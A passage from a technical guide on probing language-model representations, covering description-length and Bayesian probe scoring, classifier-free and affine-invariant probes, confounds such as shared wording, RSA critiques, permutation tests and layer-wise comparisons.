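The variational code gave the same pattern. On layer 1, training pruned the probe's hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task, compared with 272 and 260 for the control. Code length was also more stable than accuracy, which ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed.

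Voita and Titov say that accuracy is misleading for the word vectors, where it is higher on the control task, but this criticism seems unfair. The word vectors carry no context, so they can't determine the part of speech of a word like "love", while the control label is fully predictable from the word alone. The accuracies correctly reflect this difference. The code length also shows that the random control labels take much more data to learn.

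Both codes remain in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version of the online code that updates the probe after every example. But with few prompts, the result will depend on how the researcher regularises the probe. Voita and Titov had about 950 words in their first block alone, whereas a logistic regression trained on 16 prompts in thousands of dimensions fits them perfectly and can be badly overconfident about the next ones. If it gives the true slope of the next prompt a probability of 0.001, encoding that slope takes 10 bits instead of 3.

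### Model evidence

A researcher can also score a form of probe by averaging over all the probes of that form. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the Bayesian model evidence, the probability that a random probe assigns to the true labels on average:

p(y | h) = ∫ p(y | h, θ) p(θ) dθ

θ stands for the probe's weights, and the prior p(θ) describes how likely each setting is before training. If the probe's form is too simple, no setting gives the labels a high probability. If it is too flexible, the probe spreads its probability over many possible labellings. At the extreme, a probe that treats all 2²⁵⁶ labellings of 256 prompts as equally likely gives the true one a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

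The evidence is closely related to description length. The probability of all the labels is the product of each label's probability given the earlier ones, so −log₂ of the evidence is the online code length for a probe updated by Bayes' rule after every label. The main difference is that Immer and colleagues choose the number of hidden layers and the weight decay that maximise the evidence for each set of vectors before they compare the sets.

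Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat trained ones. This baseline is easy to beat because it uses a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, which removes even the word's identity. For labels of words and of grammatical links, the best probe for the trained vectors usually had at least one hidden layer. For tense, the evidence was higher with fastText than with BERT. fastText is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector built from its parts.

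Linear probes could also be too flexible. With weak weight decay, a linear probe on BERT fitted its training words much better than new ones, and when each weight had its own penalty, many weights shrank almost to zero. On two tasks about whole texts, a linear probe was best for every set of vectors, but the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that these probes had only learned the most common answer. When a simple probe does best, the information may therefore be missing rather than arranged in a simple way.

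### Methods without a classifier

*DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) avoids choosing a classifier because the choice affects the result. On one of the paper's tasks, accuracy varied by up to about 8 per cent between training runs of the same classifier. The method starts with every training example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest. It rejects a merger if the convex hull of the new cluster, the smallest convex region that contains it, would overlap with a cluster of another label. It stops when no more mergers are possible.

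If the clustering ends with one cluster per label, a flat boundary can separate any two labels. BERT and ELMo each produced one cluster for each of 17 parts of speech, and a linear classifier fit the training data perfectly. RoBERTa-large produced 1,487 clusters, although a linear classifier still got 99.97 per cent of the training words right. A few words on the wrong side of a boundary can evidently break up the clusters, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how far the vectors are from being separable.

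In 768 dimensions, two labels that cover at most 769 words in total are almost always separable, whatever the words are. The slope study has only 256 prompts, so the method would return eight clusters even if the slopes were shuffled. The number of clusters therefore can't test a hypothesis in that study.

The distances between clusters are more informative. Zhou and Srikumar measured the smallest distance between the hulls of any two labels and found that it rose and then fell over the layers of BERT, as did the accuracy of the best classifier. After fine-tuning on a task about semantic relations, the distance in the last layer grew from 0.421 to 4.734 and accuracy rose from 86.85 to 90.03 per cent. But multiplying all vectors by ten would multiply the distances by ten, so comparing layers or models requires a common scale.

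Assigning each test example to the nearest cluster gives a prediction without a trained classifier. Across models, the accuracy of these predictions correlated strongly with that of the best classifier. The method still makes linear assumptions, because it checks every merger by looking for a flat boundary.

### Is the most powerful probe the best one?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors reduces uncertainty about the label:

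I(label; vectors) = entropy(label) − entropy(label | vectors)

No probe can predict labels at a lower average cost than entropy(label | vectors). If the probe's cost is c bits per label, then

I(label; vectors) ≥ entropy(label) − c

A better probe has a lower c and brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, any probe that predicts the labels of new examples from the vectors shows that the vectors contain the information, so it makes no sense to ask whether they contain it or the probe has learned the task.

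A network computes its vectors from the sentence, and computation can't add information about a label, so no layer can hold more of that information than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, every layer holds exactly as much. In the slope task, the coordinates determine the slope, so each prompt carries all log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Under the same assumption, every layer of the model does too, even if the model is untrained, so a perfect probe would tell us only about the prompts.

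Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more BERT's vectors reveal than a control, which replaces each vector with a fixed vector for the word. Using deep networks as probes and fastText as the control, they found that BERT's vectors revealed more about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages. They revealed more about grammatical relations in all 11, but by at most 12 per cent of the labels' entropy.

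In Turkish, the estimate for parts of speech was negative, at −0.13 bits. The true value can't be negative, because the control is a function of BERT's vectors. The probe extracted less information from BERT's vectors than from fastText's, which they attribute to limited training data. So even in their own experiments, the results depended on how easy the information was to extract.

Ease of extraction is also the main reply to their argument, and they grant its importance. The rest of the model can't use an ideal probe, because its later layers have fixed weights and limited size, and the final step is usually a single matrix. A layer can therefore make a slope usable that was only implicit in the coordinates, without changing the amount of information. Description length measures ease of extraction by counting the data a probe needs. It doesn't follow that probes must be linear, since later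 layers also contain non-linear steps.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control, randomising the labels and randomising the vectors, are equivalent for choosing a probe.

If the hypothesis is about arrangement, the case for the most powerful probe fails for another reason. Any one-to-one transformation of the vectors preserves their information about the slope, but it can scatter prompts that were close together or put the slopes in a different order. A probe that can undo every such transformation can't distinguish one arrangement from another. The limits on the probe are therefore part of what the hypothesis claims. (The same difficulty returns when researchers use very flexible maps to change hidden states.)

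### Which limits survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive limits on the probe from what a model's outputs leave undetermined. A language model ends by multiplying its final vector γ(x) for the input x by a readout matrix Λ, which gives a score for every token. Suppose that another model has vectors γ*(x) of the same length and a matrix Λ*, and gives the same scores for every input:

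Λ* γ*(x) = Λ γ(x)

If the columns of Λ* are linearly independent, we can solve for the other model's vectors:

γ*(x) = (Λ*ᵀΛ*)⁻¹ Λ*ᵀΛ γ(x)

One model's vectors are therefore a linear function of the other's. This function is invertible if the columns of Λ are also independent and the vectors γ(x) span the whole space. If the readout has an offset for each token, the relation can also include a constant shift, which makes it affine.

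In the earlier example with two slopes and two wordings, prompt P1 was at (5, 1), P2 with the same slope was at (−5, 1), and P3 with the same wording was at (5, −1). Suppose these are final vectors, and a second model makes the second number ten times larger and the matching readout weights ten times smaller. Its outputs are identical to the first model's. But P1 is now at (5, 10), which is still 10 away from P2 but 20 away from P3 instead of 2, so the prompts cluster by slope instead of wording. Raw distances in the last layer can therefore differ between models with identical outputs.

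It seems reasonable to require that a family of probes can express the same findings for both models. Lee and Kondor also require a shallow family, by which they mean a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, or all weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of such functions. They prove that if such a family remains the same under every invertible affine map, it contains either only the zero function or exactly the polynomials up to some degree. Exponentials, for example, are excluded because stretching the coordinates turns eˣ into e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on, and no finite set of functions can produce them all as weighted sums.

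A linear probe is a polynomial of degree 1 in the hidden state, and the structural probe's squared distance is a polynomial of degree 2 in two hidden states. If each hidden state h becomes Ah + c, with A invertible, the shift c cancels out of every difference, and replacing the structural probe's matrix B with BA⁻¹ gives the same distances at the same rank. A probe that only rescales the original dimensions cannot always be adjusted to give the same outputs after such a change.

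The theorem excludes small network probes because it requires the probes to form a linear space. Network probes with ten hidden units don't depend on the choice of coordinates, since they can absorb an affine map by changing their first layer of weights, but the sum of two such networks may need 20 units. Structural probes of limited rank aren't a linear space either, although they lie within one. The theorem is therefore a good reason to avoid probes tied to individual dimensions, but a weaker reason to prefer polynomials to small networks.

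### When degree 2 helps

A probe needs degree 2 when the label depends on whether two features match. Suppose one feature is 1 if Patricia is reading and −1 if she is swimming, and a second feature is defined the same way for Oliver. Their product is 1 if both people are doing the same thing, but no weighted sum of the features separates the matching cases from the others. Lee and Kondor placed two such features in 64 dimensions and got an accuracy of 0.501 with a linear probe and 1.000 with a quadratic one.

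They also probed three small Pythia models for whether a subject and verb agree in number. They first trained 30 linear probes on single words and combined the scores for the subject and the verb into a vector of 60 numbers. They then used three types of probe to predict agreement from this vector. The quadratic part of the rank-1 probe is the product of two weighted sums of the scores, while the full quadratic probe has a separate weight for every product of two scores.

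| Pythia model | Linear | Rank-1 quadratic | Full quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The rank-1 probe's AUC is 16.8 to 20.0 points higher than the linear probe's. Agreement is by construction a question about matching features, so the experiment can't show how often linear probes miss something in general. It does show that a probe family of the right degree can still be too large. The full quadratic probe scored at least 0.995 on its training data but did worse than the rank-1 probe on new examples. The problem would be far greater on raw hidden states, since a full quadratic in 4,000 dimensions has about 8 million coefficients.

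The theorem about affine maps applies only to the vectors that enter the readout. Two models with the same outputs can compute them differently, so their middle layers need not be related by an affine map, or by any map. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker or only approximate symmetries, which could allow other families of probes. Most probing studies examine middle layers, where the choice of polynomials is a plausible convention but doesn't follow from the theorem.

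### Choosing and reporting capacity

The hypothesis should determine the form of the probe. A linear classifier suits the hypothesis that a label can be read from the layer, a constrained map suits a hypothesis about how prompts are arranged, and a product suits the hypothesis that two features match. The researcher should then train probes of that form over a range of capacities and choose the smallest whose score on separate validation prompts is close to the best.

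For a constrained map, rank is a convenient measure of capacity because it doesn't depend on the coordinates. Limiting rank doesn't usefully constrain a classifier with two labels, because a single direction in thousands of dimensions can fit any labelling of 256 prompts. Such a classifier needs fewer input dimensions or stronger weight decay. The effects of both depend on vector scale, so researchers should report how they standardised the vectors.

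Every setting needs a control task with the same probe and the same amount of data. The software for *Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) automates such comparisons. The paper warns that a fall in selectivity as capacity grows suggests that the probe has become flexible enough to fit random labels. It recommends comparing trends over the whole range of capacities instead of scores at one setting. It also recommends comparing vectors of the same size where possible, since shorter vectors may reach their best score at a lower capacity and look better for that reason alone.

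The published result should include the full curve for the real and control tasks, the number of training prompts and dimensions, and the variation between training runs. For the slope hypothesis, that would mean plotting held-out error for the true order and for permuted orders at every rank tried.

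## Ruling out confounds and testing significance

Limiting a probe's freedom protects against fits that would work for any labels, but not against confounds. A confound is a property of the prompts that produces the predicted arrangement even if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a researcher believes that a model groups prompts by the activity it is about to name, and every prompt with the answer "reading" contains the word "book". A structural probe with a single row can learn the direction in which "book" shifts the vectors. It will place new prompts correctly because they contain the word too, and its selectivity will be high because it will do badly on random labels. But the probe would do just as well on the input embeddings, the vectors that the tokens have before the first layer has computed anything.

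### Shared wording

Prompts for different tasks usually contain different words, so a probe may be able to tell them apart by vocabulary alone. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) trained logistic regressions on the averaged hidden states of three GPT-2 models to distinguish sentiment, arithmetic and factual prompts. Accuracy was 67 per cent for the smallest model, 60 for the middle one and 73 for the largest. They concluded that representations become more "task-aware" with scale, but the middle model doesn't fit that trend. More seriously, they report no baseline on the words alone, although a probe could recognise many arithmetic prompts by their numbers.

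If a probe on word counts or averaged input embeddings scores nearly as well as one on hidden states, shared wording is the likely explanation. Researchers should always report such a baseline and attribute only the improvement over it to the model's layers.

Prompts on which the baseline must fail are even better. In the earlier example, Patricia is reading, Joseph is swimming, and Oliver is doing the same thing as Patricia. Swapping the two verbs changes the answer from "reading" to "swimming" but not the word counts, so no probe on word counts can get both prompts right. The order of the sentences also needs to vary, because if Patricia always comes first, the first verb is always the answer.

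Similarity matrices have the same weakness. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compared the first layers of image-recognition networks using centred kernel alignment. Two networks with large random changes to their weights scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. Images that look alike as raw pixels stay alike in the first layer of almost any network. Cui and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of each similarity matrix K that the similarities of the inputs, K⁰, could predict:

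K′ = K − αK⁰

where α is the regression coefficient. The random pair then scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. In a larger test, the correction made it much easier to tell trained pairs from random ones in the first four of eight blocks of layers. It made almost no difference in the last four.

### Features that vary together

A researcher can spot correlated features before measuring anything by checking whether their hypothesis matrices correlate. Crossing the features is the best remedy. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, a study of brain responses, used 256 images that varied in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation. The correlations between the four features' matrices were at most 0.008 in absolute value.

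If crossing is impossible, partial correlation can remove a rival feature afterwards. If S is the table of similarities in that feature, the partial correlation of H and M is

r(H, M | S) = (r_HM − r_HS r_MS) / √[(1 − r_HS²)(1 − r_MS²)]

This is the correlation between what is left of H and M after a regression on S. For the four prompts about Pat and Joe without examples, the activity matrix correlated with M at −0.263, the name matrix correlated with M at 0.965, and the two hypothesis matrices correlated at −0.5. Controlling for the name changes the activity's alignment from −0.26 to 0.97:

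(−0.263 + 0.483) / 0.226 = 0.97

The partial correlation is 1.00 with examples and hardly changes without them, although a shared activity adds 0.35 to the similarity with examples and only 0.10 without. Partial correlation measures how consistently a feature predicts what the rival leaves unexplained, while feature weights measure how large its effect is.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used partial correlation to rule out shared wording as a confound. They tested whether 16 psychological measures, such as loneliness and life satisfaction, relate to each other in language models as they do in people's questionnaire answers. For each measure, they took the difference between a model's average hidden states for imaginary people with high and low scores. They compared the cosines between these differences with the correlations between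 the measures among 272 Taiwanese students.

Similar wording in the questions for related measures might explain the alignment, so Hsu and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the questions' embeddings. The average alignment over 14 models fell from 0.115 to 0.113 with the models' own input embeddings and to 0.110 with embeddings from a separate text encoder. These averages are weak evidence, because most of the models had little alignment to begin with. The individual results are more convincing, because no model's alignment fell by as much as 0.03, even though Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct started at 0.66.

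Partial correlation removes a confound only as well as S measures it. Suppose that wording fully determines M, that H correlates with the true wording similarity at 0.6, that S correlates with it at 0.8, and that the errors in S are unrelated to H. The partial correlation is then 0.41, even though the hypothesised feature has no effect of its own. Using two different embeddings, as Hsu and colleagues did, reduces this risk but can't eliminate it. If H and S are identical, the formula gives 0/0, and only new prompts can separate them.

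Labels can also depend on something other than the property they are supposed to record. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's written reasoning and had the model continue from there. They labelled each continuation by whether the model silently ignored the change, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Their original rule treated words such as "wait" as signs of a correction, but some of the alterations contained such words. A probe predicted these labels from Gemma-2-9B-IT's hidden states with 99.9 per cent accuracy, which is suspiciously high for such a subtle distinction. When a language model relabelled the continuations, the same type of probe on the same hidden states reached only 75.0 per cent. Jia and Mu attribute the gap to the fact that the original labels depended on the type of alteration.

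### Prompts built from the same item

Jia and Mu created up to 15 altered versions of the reasoning for a single question. If some versions are in the training set and others in the test set, a probe can recognise the question and recall its label. Its score would then fall when the researcher holds out whole questions. Splitting the data by question prevents this leak, and Jia and Mu did so in their five-fold cross-validation. Ignoring the questions in the split changed the accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, so the leak was small, possibly because different versions of one question can have different labels. Recognising the line would help a probe much more in the slope study by Yousefi and colleagues, because every prompt about a given line has the same slope.

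Hypothesis alignment needs a similar precaution even though it involves no training. If the slope study's 256 prompts are spread evenly over 16 lines and eight slopes, 1,920 of the 3,968 same-slope pairs come from the same line. A model that represents which line a prompt comes from but not the line's slope, with a similarity of 1 within a line and 0 otherwise, would still have an alignment of 0.67 with the slope hypothesis. Leaving out all same-line pairs removes this effect.

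*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) describes the same mistake in brain research, where recordings of responses to one stimulus appear in both the training and test sets. This inflated decoding accuracy more for categories that were hard to decode, so the gap between hard and easy categories looked smaller than it was. An earlier study had used confusion rates between categories as its similarity measure for RSA, so its similarity matrix was also biased.

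### Replacing the words with nonsense

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested whether syntactic probes depend on word meaning. They trained probes on ordinary English sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the real ones. The invented words, drawn from a set of 1,361, had the same part of speech and grammatical form as the words they replaced, so each sentence kept its parse tree. A probe that relies only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

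All the probes did worse on the nonsense versions. For probes trained with the parser's loss, the share of correctly recovered links (UUAS) fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline given only each word and its position.

The structural probe's results looked weaker. One baseline predicted the most common tree for each sentence length without using the words. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance Spearman shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

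The probes were trained only on real words, so part of the drop may reflect the unfamiliar input. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore don't conclude that the models lack syntax. Training the probes on nonsense sentences too would be a fairer test, but the researchers had too few invented words to do this. The baselines' scores are still informative, because a probe can do well by learning which trees are typical. Five words can form only 125 undirected trees without labels, and some are much more common than others.

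A similar test would suit hypotheses about the Patricia prompts, such as whether Oliver's activity matches Patricia's. The researcher could train the probe on ordinary activities, then test it on prompts with invented verbs ("Patricia is blicking and Joseph is dorping").

### Critiques of RSA

Several critics argue that a high RSA score is weak evidence that two systems work alike. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues note that researchers often describe high-scoring networks as good models of human vision, although these networks fail to explain most psychological experiments on vision. Their simulations show that two systems that classify objects can easily obtain high scores. They recommend studies that manipulate the images according to a theory. Crossing the features in a set of prompts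 follows the same principle.

RSA can also miss similarities. In a simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), RSA scores levelled off because correlations irrelevant to the task overshadowed the relevant ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines linear networks, in which many different hidden layers can produce the same output. RSA reliably reflected what these networks compute only if additional constraints forced a unique similarity matrix. Without these constraints, scores fluctuated unpredictably even between networks that computed the same function.

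Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Four artificial neurons respond to directions on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and an angle φ rotates all four together. For the stimuli up, right, down and left, the similarity of opposite stimuli is always 0, while the similarity of neighbours is

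ρ = sin φ cos φ

At φ = 0° all four stimuli are equally dissimilar, while at φ = 45° neighbours have a similarity of 0.5. The matrices therefore differ, even though a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases.

In this example, the alignment with a hypothesis that neighbours are more similar is 1 for any φ between 0 and 90 degrees, because correlation does not depend on the size of the difference. At φ = 0, all the similarities are equal and the correlation is undefined. When φ is close to 0, a little noise would hide the pattern.

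These results are a serious problem for inferring a shared computation from a shared similarity matrix. They matter less if the hypothesis concerns only how one model arranges its prompts, because a difference in arrangement then counts as a real difference. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), which criticises similarity analysis for hiding the roles of individual units, acknowledges that these measures were not designed to show that two systems use the same mechanism.

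### Pairs are not independent observations

One hundred prompts form 4,950 pairs, but each prompt appears in 99 of them. If one prompt has an unusual vector, all 99 of its similarities change. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that this violates the independence assumption of ordinary tests.

The usual test of a correlation r applies Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

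which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent observations. Counting pairs gives 1/√4,947, or 0.014, while counting prompts gives 1/√97, or 0.102, about seven times as much. An alignment of 0.05 would be 3.5 standard errors above zero by the first count and only 0.5 by the second. Neither count is generally right, because the proper value depends on how strongly pairs that share a prompt vary together.

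Cui and colleagues report that the Durbin–Watson test found no violation of independence in their data. This test compares only neighbouring entries in a list, but a single prompt affects entries throughout the matrix, so the result is weak evidence that the entries are independent.

### Shuffling the prompt labels

A permutation test avoids the problem by keeping M as it is and shuffling which label belongs to which prompt. In practice, the researcher puts the rows and columns of H in the same random order, recalculates the alignment, and repeats this thousands of times. Shuffling the entries of H separately would bring back the mistaken assumption that they are independent. The p-value is

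p = (number of shuffles with an alignment at least as high as the real one + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

*Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses this formula with 5,000 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001. Hsu and colleagues used 10,000 shuffles for their main comparison. This procedure is also called the Mantel test.

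The number of distinct ways to group the prompts also limits how small p can be. The four prompts about Pat and Joe can form two groups of two in only three ways: by activity, by name, or by pairing each prompt with the one that shares neither feature. With examples, the alignments of these groupings are 0.87, −0.02 and −0.86. The activity grouping ranks first, but it would do so by chance one time in three, so p is 1/3. Without examples, it ranks second and p is 2/3. More shuffles can't lower these values, because they only repeat the same three groupings.

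| Prompts, in two equal groups | Distinct groupings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |

There are (2m)! / (2 × m! × m!) ways to split 2m prompts into two groups of m. Eight prompts give 35 groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/35, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. For designs this small, it is better to evaluate every grouping than to sample them at random.

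The researcher should shuffle labels in a way that matches the experiment's design. If several prompts come from one item and share its label, they should shuffle labels between items. For 16 lines with two lines per slope, this still leaves 2,027,025 groupings. To test the activity separately from the name, the researcher should shuffle activities only among prompts with the same name. This leaves two groupings of the four prompts, so p cannot be lower than 1/2. If the researcher chose a setting because it gave the highest score, they need to repeat the selection for each shuffle.

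Probes with trained parameters need refitting after every shuffle, because their chance score may not be zero. In another analysis, Hsu and colleagues trained probes to predict people's questionnaire scores from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They calculated the correlations between the predicted scores and regressed them on the correlations in the human data. The slope was 1.96, but it averaged 0.70 when they shuffled the scores between people before fitting the probes. None of the 100 shuffles produced a slope above 1.96, so the result was significant, but comparing it with zero would have overstated the effect.

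A permutation test on one model shows whether that model's similarities are related to the labels, but not whether other models would behave the same way. For brain studies, Nili and colleagues prefer a test across at least 12 people, which supports conclusions about the wider population. The closest equivalent for language models is a test across copies of the model trained from different random starting points.

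### Noise ceilings

An alignment of 0.45 could mean that the hypothesis misses most of the arrangement, or that noise makes a higher value almost impossible. A noise ceiling estimates the best score any hypothesis could achieve. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* calculates two bounds from brain recordings. For the lower bound, it correlates each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. The upper bound includes that person in the average, which raises the correlation. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* uses only the lower bound, and treats it as a benchmark rather than a significance test.

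A frozen language model produces essentially the same hidden states whenever it processes the same prompt, so repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal any noise. The relevant variation comes instead from incidental choices such as names and wording. To measure it, a researcher can write two versions of every prompt that differ in these choices and compute a similarity matrix for each version. If the matrices correlate at 0.64 and their deviations from a common pattern are independent and equally large, a hypothesis that matches the pattern perfectly would correlate with each matrix at √0.64 = 0.8. A correlation of 0.45 would then be just over half of the achievable maximum.

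If the hypothesis matrix comes from data, the reliability of that data also limits how closely a model can match it. Hsu and colleagues split their 272 students into random halves 2,000 times and compared the correlations between measures in the two halves. The correlations in two base models' answers matched the human data less closely than the two halves typically matched each other.

*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* recommends Kendall's τ_A for comparing hypotheses when some of them predict many equal similarities, because Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are more likely to favour a simplified hypothesis with many ties over the true one. τ_A is the number of pairs of matrix entries that H and M put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the activity matrix for the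 four prompts, only 8 of the 15 pairs contain two different values, so its τ_A can't exceed 0.53.

### Untrained models as a baseline

A confound can easily produce a significant result in a permutation test. If all the "reading" prompts contain "book", their vectors will be similar even in an untrained model, and shuffling the labels will destroy the alignment. The p-value will be small even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers should therefore run the same prompts through a copy of the model with random weights, as Jalouzot and colleagues did with BERT, and compare its alignment with the trained model's.

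The difference between the two alignments needs a margin of error, which the researcher can estimate by recalculating the difference on random subsets of the prompts. The study of visual scenes draws subsets of 90 per cent, because sampling with replacement would compare some items with themselves. Because such large subsets overlap heavily, their results vary less than results from new full-size samples would. For a statistic that behaves like an average, they vary only about a third as much, so the researcher should multiply the standard deviation across subsets by three to estimate the standard error.

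A probe can do better on a trained model than on an untrained one just because the prompts share wording. Training can make a model represent individual words more distinctly without making it represent the task, so the baseline on input embeddings and the reworded prompts are still necessary.

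## Comparing layers

A layer profile plots a probe's score, or a feature's importance, across the layers of a model. Researchers use profiles to argue that a representation forms at a certain depth. A profile can peak at one layer, rise most steeply at another and first exceed its value at the input embeddings at a third, so a hypothesis about depth needs to specify which of these it predicts.

### Measuring a profile

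For a fair comparison, only the layer should change. The researcher runs each prompt once and saves the hidden states at every layer, then trains the same form of probe on each layer with the same training prompts and scores it on the same test prompts. Every layer should also get the same list of ranks and penalties to try and the same number of random restarts. The penalty should be chosen separately for each layer because the best value depends on the scale of that layer's vectors.

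Layer zero, the input embeddings, is a baseline where a probe can use only the words themselves. If all prompts end in the same token, their last-token embeddings are identical, so a probe that reads them scores at chance even when earlier words in the prompt reveal the answer. In that case, the average embedding of all tokens in the prompt is a better baseline.

### Why raw scores can mislead

Hidden-state vectors usually grow longer with depth. If they become three times longer and nothing else changes, every squared distance becomes nine times larger, and so does every feature weight fitted to those distances. A classifier can then make the same predictions with weights a third as large, which reduces a penalty on squared weights to a ninth. The same settings therefore constrain the classifier less in the later layer.

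The dominant dimensions also change from layer to layer, which can make comparisons misleading. Timkey and van Schijndel found an apparent decline of word meaning in late layers that disappeared when they standardised the vectors. Uneven scaling affects comparisons of whole layers too. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six transformers that predict a column of a table from solved examples. Some pairs of layers had a high average cosine similarity but a low centred kernel alignment, possibly because attention stretches certain dimensions. The researcher should therefore standardise separately at each layer, using only the training prompts.

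### One profile, four questions

Suppose the prompts about Patricia, Joseph and Oliver use four activities, and each prompt mentions two of them. The average embedding reveals which two, so a probe on layer zero can guess Oliver's activity correctly half the time. The table gives invented results for a five-layer model, in per cent or percentage points.

| Layer | Accuracy | Gain over previous layer | Accuracy with embeddings added | Gain over embeddings alone | Accuracy of layer 2's probe |
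|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | 50 | – | 31 |
| 1 | 54 | 4 | 56 | 6 | 47 |
| 2 | 74 | 20 | 76 | 26 | 74 |
| 3 | 82 | 8 | 85 | 35 | 77 |
| 4 | 84 | 2 | 89 | 39 | 73 |
| 5 | 76 | −8 | 92 | 42 | 38 |

Accuracy is highest at layer 4, but the largest gain comes at layer 2. Layer 5 adds the most when combined with the embeddings, even though its own accuracy is lower than layer 4's. This could happen if layer 5 blurs similar activities, such as reading and writing, because the embeddings show which of the two the prompt mentions. The last column shows how well the probe trained at layer 2 works on the other layers without retraining. It does fairly well on layers 3 and 4 but poorly on layer 5, where a newly trained probe gets 76 per cent, so layer 5 still has much of the information, but in a form that the layer 2 probe can't decode.

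With 400 test prompts, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such independent accuracies has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The layers are tested on the same prompts, which usually makes the standard error of the difference smaller, but the two-point rise from layer 3 to layer 4 is still weak evidence that layer 4 is better.

### Where the score rises

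Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that if a model processes language in stages, each stage belongs where its information first appears, not where the total is highest. They measure the gain at layer ℓ in two ways:

- Simple gain = accuracy(ℓ) − accuracy(ℓ − 1)
- Conditional gain = accuracy(ℓ and ℓ − 1 together) − accuracy(ℓ − 1)

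The conditional version gives the probe both layers' vectors, so a layer isn't penalised for dropping information that the previous layer had. Each positive gain is divided by the sum of all positive gains so that tasks can be compared. In the invented profile, the positive simple gains add up to 34 points, and layer 2 accounts for 59 per cent of them. This calculation excludes the loss at layer 5.

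The experiments used seven BERT models with 12 layers each, trained on seven languages. One pair of tasks was to predict the part of speech of words used with their most common tag, and of words used with a rarer one. The other pair was to find a word's parent and grandparent in the parse tree. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest conditional gain | Share of gains in layers 1–3 |
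|---|---|---|---|
| Common tags | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Rarer tags | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy on rarer tags peaks at later layers than accuracy on common ones, but its largest gain comes at earlier layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features that matter most for these tasks are surprisingly shallow. That may be partly an effect of the design. A guess based on the word alone is usually wrong for the rarer tags, so their accuracy starts low and has a lot of room to rise at layer 1, the first layer with access to context.

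Results also differed between models, with layer 1 supplying 44 per cent of the gains for common tags in the Finnish model and none in the German and Turkish ones. Residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer's computations, further complicate the comparison. If information became unreadable at one layer and readable again at the next, the comparison would credit the second layer with information it had not produced.

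### What a layer adds to the embeddings

Subtracting the embeddings' score from each layer's score shifts the profile down without changing its shape. It can also hide information that a layer adds. Suppose a layer contains the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words are unambiguous, so the layer would score below the embeddings, even though it contains exactly the information they lack.

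Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the embeddings to both probes:

Conditional score = score(embeddings and layer) − score(embeddings and zeros)

The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. The scores measure, in bits, how much a linear classifier's uncertainty about the label falls. Simple subtraction gave ELMo's first layer above the embeddings 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and its second layer 0.16. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers was half as large. In RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers, but the conditional scores showed that only the part already available in the embeddings fades. Both methods showed the same trends across layers for named entities and sentiment.

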